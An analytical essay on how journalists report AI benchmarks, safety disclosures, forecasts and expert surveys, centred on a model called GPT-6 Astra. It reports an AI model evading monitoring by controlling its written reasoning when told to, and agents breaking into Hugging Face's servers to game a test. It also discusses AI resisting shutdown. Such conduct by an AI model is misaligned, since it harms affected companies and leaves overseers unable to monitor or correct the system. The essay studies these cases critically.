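OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's 99.9 percent score in its second paragraph. A table compares this with 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't give the 62.7 percent figure. A reporter who copied the row without the footnote would have compared results from different tests.

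Buntz (2026) reported both results on launch day in a twelve-word headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving one out. The software developer Simon Willison also gave both scores and explained the difference.

Lack of time is a better excuse, but only a partial one. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported a score of 98.6 percent from material that OpenAI had given journalists before the launch. He still warned that the score wasn't straightforward to compare with other models' scores, because OpenAI had mentioned its own harness in its notes. He also knew that Nvidia had reported a perfect score in August with a harness it had built, although on the public set of games rather than the restricted set used for Astra's published scores. According to The Next Web, the model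 inside Nvidia's harness was Claude Opus 5, the one listed at 30.2 percent in OpenAI's table.

Other reports gave both scores but emphasized the higher one. The headline of ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* says that Astra surpasses humans in the ability to tackle the unknown. The 62.7 percent comes two paragraphs later, with a warning that OpenAI has not achieved AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says that the 99.9 percent should always be quoted with a caveat. Its explanation goes slightly too far in saying that the Standard harness strips out the model's memory after every move, because Astra could keep its notes.

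The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* compares the 99.9 percent with an average of 48 percent for human testers and omits the caveat about the harness. Its human figure seems to conflict with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Both could be true if at least one person solved each game but a typical person did not solve them all. Readers' idea of Astra's lead will depend heavily on which human figure they see.

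To its credit, The Next Web acknowledged days after the launch that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without the caveat. Readers who saw only the original articles would still have the wrong comparison.

### Scores that change, and tests the model failed

A score that a reporter copies accurately can change on the source page an hour later. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. The first copy gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test. The figure was 78 percent later that afternoon and 83 percent the next day, and has since returned to 87.8 percent. Astra's own score stayed at 97.6 percent throughout, so a reporter who used the table on launch evening would have given Astra a lead of about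 20 points instead of about 10.

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a health test. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6 percent in the advance draft to 99.9 percent in the announcement, possibly because the two figures come from different effort settings. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter results were 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort.

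Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get a better number. They also complained that the system card gave barely any detail about OpenAI's test for false statements, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI found last-minute changes unsurprising but wanted companies to state what they had changed. OpenAI did so for at least one later correction. In a note dated 22 September in the full system card, OpenAI (2026), it explained that a wrong setting had affected Astra's health scores. It therefore helps to look at the dates before checking an old article against the card.

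Readers can also look for what the model did badly. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. Astra was also behind on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 61.2 to 65.7. It completed only 41.4 percent of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work, although this was the highest score in the table.

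Buntz reported Astra's third place on the Artificial Analysis index. A launch report in The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, instead relayed OpenAI's claim to outperform every rival, without mentioning the results in OpenAI's table that contradicted it.

### What a 50 percent success rate hides

Some measures of progress need a caveat to be understood. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is best known for its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

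Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay, describes the method. METR records how long software tasks take people, measures how often a model succeeds at each task, and fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A simple version of such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if the horizon is eight hours and b is 1, the odds of success double each time the task length halves.

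| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

A headline could describe this model as able to do a full day's work, fairly dependable on two-hour tasks, or nearly always right on five-minute tasks. Readers can't tell which the reporter means without the success rate. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent success, so a reporter can easily give both.

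Whether a 50 percent success rate is good enough depends on the use. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, points out that a model that succeeds half the time is valuable when a person checks its output but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. For dangerous uses, though, a 50 percent success rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If five attempts to break into a computer each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 97 percent.

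Time horizons are easy to misread in other ways too. One of the lead researchers wrote in a January note (METR, 2026) that a horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI can work independently. AI is usually much faster than a person.

The figures are also imprecise. The online discussion of *How to game the METR plot* quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One reason, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is that the measure depends on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May 2026 the best models had reached the upper end of this range of task lengths, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A report that gives a newer model's horizon to the minute therefore implies more precision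 than METR claims.

### Launch reports and the dangers OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the system card to seven points, which a reporter could read in a few minutes. Two of them contain bad news. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, because OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra had more control over what it wrote.

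According to the overview, the evidence for the second finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did.

| Report | Critical rating | Harder to monitor | OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring | Broke restrictions less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
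| Axios | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The Next Web (launch report) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gulf News | No | No | No | No |

Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* is the most reassuring of these reports. It says that Astra has stronger safeguards and had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but doesn't mention the Critical rating, which was a main reason for those safeguards. The report is about 300 words long, which could explain the omission, but it includes an example about apartment hunting and the terms of an old agreement with Microsoft.

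The Next Web's launch report has the opposite fault. Its full headline describes "a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight", which sounds as if Astra did so on its own initiative. The article never mentions OpenAI's instruction to evade the monitors. It objects to reports that Claude "hacked" three companies during tests, on the grounds that the models had done what the exercise called for, but the same objection applies to its own headline.

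The finding is less alarming because the model was told to defeat the monitors, but it still matters. OpenAI monitors its models in case their training fails to make them behave well. Monitors that a model can defeat when told to may also fail against a model that misbehaves for some other reason. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) is short, but it explains that the monitoring problem appeared in tests of Astra's ability to escape oversight. It also includes OpenAI's view that the model still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Its weakness is that it reports OpenAI president Greg Brockman saying he believes the company has reached AGI, but not that ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

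A system card is useful to compare with a launch report because both come out at the same time and cover the same model. But OpenAI chose the tests and wrote the card, so an article that reproduced all seven points would still leave out any danger that OpenAI had missed or decided not to publish.

### Why the first report is often the last

Much of the information that would have improved the launch reports came out later. Forlini's article on the changing scores appeared the next day, The Next Web published its correction a few days after the launch, and OpenAI corrected the health scores on 22 September, by which time reporters had other launches to cover.

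Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow that newsrooms rarely check later whether a product worked, because such questions take longer to answer and "by then we've often moved on". In the same article, Felix Simon says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Both habits favour the company making an announcement, which chooses the day, the tests and the demonstrations. Its claims reach readers before anyone outside has had time to check them.

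Lack of follow-up affects coverage of dangers as well as benefits. If a company discloses a danger at launch, reporters may cover it once and never ask whether the promised safeguards worked. Simon describes a "hype cycle" in which coverage first divides into utopian and dystopian stories and becomes more nuanced only after some months. A new model may be released before coverage of the old one reaches that stage.

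The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains some of reporters' incentives in an essay republished by Nieman Lab in 2024. A reporter who has persuaded an editor that a technology is the next big thing has little reason to ask sceptical questions, because the answers might kill the story. A reporter investigating a large company's misconduct has the opposite incentive, since the story is stronger without the company's side. Lee also found that careful reporting of good news attracts few readers. When Waymo reported 75 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over more than 7 million driverless miles, another reporter told Lee of plans to "write something short that no one will want to read".

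One of Lee's examples is a November 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI staff had warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity, an AI system called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Lee complained that the report omitted published research that would have helped readers judge the claim. Astra's 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 makes Reuters' interest in mathematics look more justified now, but Lee's complaint still holds because readers in 2023 had no way to tell whether the warning was reasonable.

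Follow-up reporting does happen, but having more time does not guarantee a correct explanation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* returned to Astra's scores after safety concerns led OpenAI to drop its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The article gives both ARC-AGI-3 results and examines Brockman's claim. But it also says Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization", when the difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 results came from how the harness managed the model's memory.

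### An older list of pitfalls

Many of these problems are older than ChatGPT. In September 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used more than 50 news articles to compile a list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism, which they published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They objected to articles that described AI as acting by itself, compared it carelessly with people, repeated companies' publicity, treated company staff as neutral, played down limitations, or gave performance figures without caveats.

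The pitfall about performance figures applies to the 99.9 percent score. The one about publicity also applies, since several headlines used Brockman's phrase "AGI era". Treating staff as neutral is the same problem as treating invested sources as neutral.

Reporters now need to handle comparisons between AI and people more carefully. In 2022 they could often dismiss a claim that AI had matched human performance as hype. ARC Prize has since tested about 500 members of the public and found that Astra needed fewer moves than they did on most levels. Leaving this result out to avoid hype would mislead readers, just as exaggerating it would. An article should report the comparison and specify that it concerns the number of moves in simple games.

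The warning against describing AI as acting by itself is the most outdated. Agents now carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and "the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers" is a fair description of what happened in July 2026. The warning is still useful when reports describe motives. "Tries to evade oversight" implies that the model has its own aim, which a test cannot establish if the model was instructed to evade oversight.

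The list also discouraged journalists from presenting AI as too mysterious to understand. One reader of the newsletter asked whether it might still be reasonable to call general-purpose language models a "black box". OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor gives that question more force, but this specific finding doesn't mean nobody can understand the model.

The list's largest gap is that it mainly covers exaggeration. The Gulf News report avoids most of the pitfalls but still omits the Critical rating, so checking for hype needs to be combined with checking what the company disclosed.

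### Reading a timeline

A forecast needs other checks because there is no result yet to compare it with. A predicted date is of little use until the reader knows what event it refers to, how likely the forecaster thinks the event is, what conditions apply, when the forecaster made the forecast, and what the forecaster stands to gain.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a good test case. The institute surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median probability for that agreement was 80 percent. A headline such as "Experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the condition.

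The condition makes a considerable difference. If the typical expert sees an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and in that case an even chance that it comes by 2050, then:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the typical expert thinks it more likely than not that AGI will not have arrived by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person, but they show that the panel's 50 percent date is later than 2050.

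The definition of AGI matters as much as the condition. The panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". ARC Prize requires it to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The AI Impacts survey of researchers uses yet another definition. So if Brockman believes that AGI has arrived and an expert on the panel expects it in 2050, they may disagree much less about what Astra can do than the dates suggest.

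| Forecast or target | Event | Date | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Median, if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI takes over AI research, and superintelligence soon follows | 2027 | The most likely single year when the forecasters published it |
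| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance, and each year after that a smaller chance. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year but thinks the event will probably happen later. A report that says only "Forecasters predict superintelligence in 2027" omits the later medians.

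Forecasts also go out of date. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 may be too late. But faster progress on benchmarks need not bring forward the date for every desk job by the same amount. The AI Futures Project also revises its forecasts. Its April 2026 update estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A reporter who quotes *AI 2027* in October 2026 should therefore check the project's latest forecasts.

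OpenAI's target needs the most scrutiny for self-interest. A target states what a company is trying to do, and it doesn't include a probability of success unless the company gives one. An ambitious target can help OpenAI attract staff and investors, and Forlini mentions a possible stock market listing in 2027. The target may still be sincere and even accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an AI "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, but it had defined the goal and made the measurements itself. The AI Futures Project has a different interest, because it wants people to prepare for rapid progress and gets more attention when the dates it predicts are near.

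In October 2026, one newspaper could truthfully print "AI that does its own research could arrive within two years, says OpenAI" and another "Human-level AI is decades away, typical expert says". Readers of the first might expect upheaval before the next American presidential election, while readers of the second might leave the issue to the next generation. The headlines refer to different events, and the first reports a company's target while the second reports the middle of a panel's conditional forecasts.

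A reporter could include the missing details in two sentences: "In a survey this spring, the typical expert saw an 80 percent chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms top professionals at every desk job. If that does happen by 2100, the typical expert expects it around 2050."

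## Weighing what experts say and what they leave unsaid

Reporters usually quote individual experts, who may be far from typical. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 with a survey in which the average expert expected slower progress. Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ even more, so a reporter can get almost any number by choosing whom to call. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 percent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

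Interviewing more people doesn't make a sample representative if they all come from the same circle. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent and another at 10 percent or more. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence of these twelve people's views, but not of their colleagues' views.

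### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The best-known attempt to find out what researchers as a group think is a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research organization that studies the future of AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people, everyone the organizers could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organizers paid participants, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, took part.

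In response to one version of a question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 70 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 17 percent.

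Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. He also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. A reporter who asks several chatbots about the danger may therefore think researchers agree more than they do.

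AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents slightly different questions. It asked some about extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years, and others about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the second. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet naming it raised the median. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5 to 10, but the result shows that a precise-looking figure can depend on a few words in the question.

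AI Impacts conducted the next round in December 2024 and published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organizers sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 replies.

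| Result | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 2098 |

Researchers' mean estimate of the danger rose by only about 2 points, but a headline could say that their estimate had doubled. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

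Wording affected the dates even more than the probabilities. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some respondents were asked about machines that can accomplish every task, and others about automating all labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2024 round the answers were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for labour, a gap of 56 years. According to Portfolio, the organizers don't know why the gap is so large. A newspaper that prints only one of these dates leaves its readers unaware that the survey's answers were inconsistent.

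Researchers could also be concerned about extinction without considering it the most pressing problem. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. They were split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34 percent saying they would be most optimistic with faster progress, 34 percent with slower progress and 29 percent with the current pace.

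Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its headline from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. As Portfolio describes it, 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The headline turns this finding about priorities into one about whether researchers worry at all. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent but worries most about disinformation would not be among the 3 percent.

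### Who answered, and who counts as an expert

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 round did not reply. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results are skewed, a problem called non-response bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous round by its lead researcher, suspected that researchers with little concern about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, replied that even a strong bias would leave a substantial minority worried. He estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer and made up 40 percent of respondents, they would make up about 20 percent of everyone invited.

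His reasoning also works for the 51 percent of respondents in 2024 who put the risk at 10 percent or more. If these researchers were r times as likely to reply as the others, then:

true share = observed share / (observed share + r × (1 − observed share))

| How many times as likely the worried were to reply | Share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 51% |
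| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |

The median of 10 percent depends heavily on who replied. If the worried researchers were only 5 percent more likely to reply, fewer than half of all those invited would put the risk that high. The finding that many researchers consider the risk serious is much more robust, because the worried researchers would have to be ten times as likely to reply for that share to fall below a tenth.

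AI Impacts argues that the real bias is small, citing its 2023 survey. About 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Only 10.3 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety movement. Researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have responded out of concern about something they had barely considered.

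The last of these points is the strongest reply to the charge of bias. But if people who have hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines give the same answer as everyone else, it isn't clear what expertise the answer draws on. Someone can know enough about training models to publish a paper on image recognition without having considered whether governments could stop a model. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, but says the survey is useful because it disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

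Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays criticism of how AI Impacts framed the questions in the 2023 round of its survey and of the organization's links. AI Impacts has affiliations in the AI safety community, but it replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any donor. Anyone can at least check the effect of the wording, because AI Impacts publishes the questions and the anonymous answers.

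Choosing people by their publications also leaves some experts out. The organizers think their 2024 sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers may know more about the newest models than most professors do, and they may also have a financial stake in those models.

Other surveys define expertise differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds. Each needed either at least three substantial research contributions or at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or policy institute. Colleagues nominated some of them, and others nominated themselves. These specialists have probably thought harder about AI risk than the average conference author, but people who consider a risk important are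 also more likely to make a career of studying it.

The figures from different groups are easy to confuse.

| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI risk specialists, 2026 | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
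| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, an article about human extinction, reports the specialists' 10 percent figure. But a single very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the specialists could expect a catastrophe by this definition and still consider extinction far-fetched. The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the difference between attendees and researchers to people choosing to attend. The table shows the attendees' estimate from before they heard the speakers.

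All of these surveys may be out of date. AI Impacts collected its newest answers 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll from October 2026 in which almost 40 percent of researchers wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, and 22.3 percent said AGI already existed. The poll covered only 103 people, so even if they were a random sample, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points.

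### Whether silence comes from ignorance

An expert may leave out a danger because she doesn't know the arguments for it. Severin Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, what objections they had, and how they reacted to the main arguments. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way. For example, an AI finishing a calculation and an AI running a factory would both have a reason to avoid being switched off.

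The experts fell into two broad camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may fail to control. The experts who knew least about the safety concepts tended to be the least concerned about catastrophe.

The survey doesn't establish that ignorance causes the lack of concern. A researcher who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it, so the lack of concern may cause the unfamiliarity. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. An engineer who has watched a program find an unwanted shortcut to its goal may understand part of the argument better than someone who has memorized the term. The sample is also small. Even if the 111 were a random selection of AI experts, the true figure could be between about 13 and 29 percent.

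Field also found that 78 percent of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who had never heard of instrumental convergence must have agreed. They might leave these risks out of an interview because they feel unqualified to discuss them, not because they consider them unimportant.

Ignorance can affect warnings as well as reassurance. Field's survey measured familiarity with concepts from one side of the debate. A matching survey would test whether people who fear extinction know how laboratories grow viruses, how power companies isolate a failing part of the grid, or how long businesses take to adopt new software. Some of the best-informed objections to extinction scenarios come from people who know these subjects.

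### Informed experts who reject the danger

An expert can know the theory and still reject it, as LeCun does. In 2019 he publicly debated instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and resists being switched off because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were off. LeCun replied that the robot would lose any reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that engineers could build safeguards into its goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people and other animals the drive to dominate, and that a machine could be intelligent without it.

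The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this view. SMARTmania reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, mainly to learn how a test scored them and to outwit it. They could break into another company's servers without wanting to dominate anyone, because the break-in served their existing task. This is closer to what Russell described. LeCun can still reply that the goals or safeguards were badly designed and that engineers can fix them. The attack doesn't show whether such fixes would work for a far more capable system.

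Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in biology, argues that intelligence alone is not enough to cause physical destruction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he discusses a scenario in which AI designs a virus that kills everyone. He points out that making a virus depends on the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings, and that one misplaced part can ruin the whole. If a good design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be very easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers in the same article that AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That person could do the physical work for the AI, but the biology would be just as hard. Xing's objection makes this scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it is weaker against a scenario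 in which people have already handed over control of laboratories or weapons.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the claim that AI will kill everyone. She told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years fails this test because nobody would be left to confirm it. Her objection is strongest against warnings that describe no steps between today's models and extinction. People who issue warnings could answer this objection by saying what they expect to see first and by when. For example, they might expect an AI to copy itself to outside servers and survive attempts to remove it.

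In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compiled the list of pitfalls in AI journalism, argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the record of millions of crashes. Human extinction has no such record, and no accepted theory links today's AI to it, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities of extinction from AI as guesses that look like measurements.

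AI Impacts accepts that the figures are rough but replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who lets companies build a more powerful model is implicitly betting that it won't cause a disaster. That is a fair point, but Narayanan and Kapoor also give a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Their argument doesn't show that the risk is close to zero, though, because it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0 percent.

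If any of these sceptics talks to a reporter about AI and doesn't mention extinction, the most likely explanation is that they have considered the arguments for that risk and disagree with them. Readers can easily check this in their published work. Most quoted experts have no such record, and a reader who assumes they don't know the arguments may be wrong, because they too may have considered them and disagreed.

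### When experts can't speak freely

Experts who know of a danger and take it seriously may still stay silent because they could lose money or their job by speaking. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned.

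Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the clause should not have been there, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. Altman's statement that nobody had lost equity did not answer the main complaint, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

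In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to outside bodies, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. They explained that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

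Some of this has changed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars large AI developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers staff who work on assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. It protects reports to managers and the authorities but not interviews with journalists, so a researcher who tells a newspaper about a worrying test result could still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

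Experts seem to find it easier to give general warnings than specific ones. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade on camera that the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent, a figure he called absurdly high. He could say so without disclosing anything about an unreleased model. If employees can discuss extinction in the abstract but not recent test results, reporters will hear a lot about distant danger but little of the evidence about current systems.

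### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Companies can also influence what experts say by deciding which research to publish. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (WIRED, December 2025), four unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on ways AI could harm the economy. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

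Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to WIRED, he had concluded that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. In an internal memo addressing these concerns, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems.

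OpenAI told WIRED that its economists rigorously analyze how people use AI and how it affects the economy, including where disruption may arise, and that the team's work had expanded since the company hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. OpenAI had published unwelcome findings before. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), its researchers and a co-author estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 percent of American workers.

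Cunningham's message makes the case stronger than anonymous sources alone would, because he signed it and sent it to people who knew the work. But the central allegation is still unproven. WIRED did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had blocked because of its conclusions. The four sources may have learned of the same events independently, or they may have been repeating one another. A manager who delays a paper could be hiding its findings, protecting customers' data or asking for better evidence, and a disappointed author may not be able to tell which.

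Kwon's memo fits both interpretations. A company could sincerely want its staff to propose remedies, and the same policy could delay every paper that reports a harm without a ready remedy.

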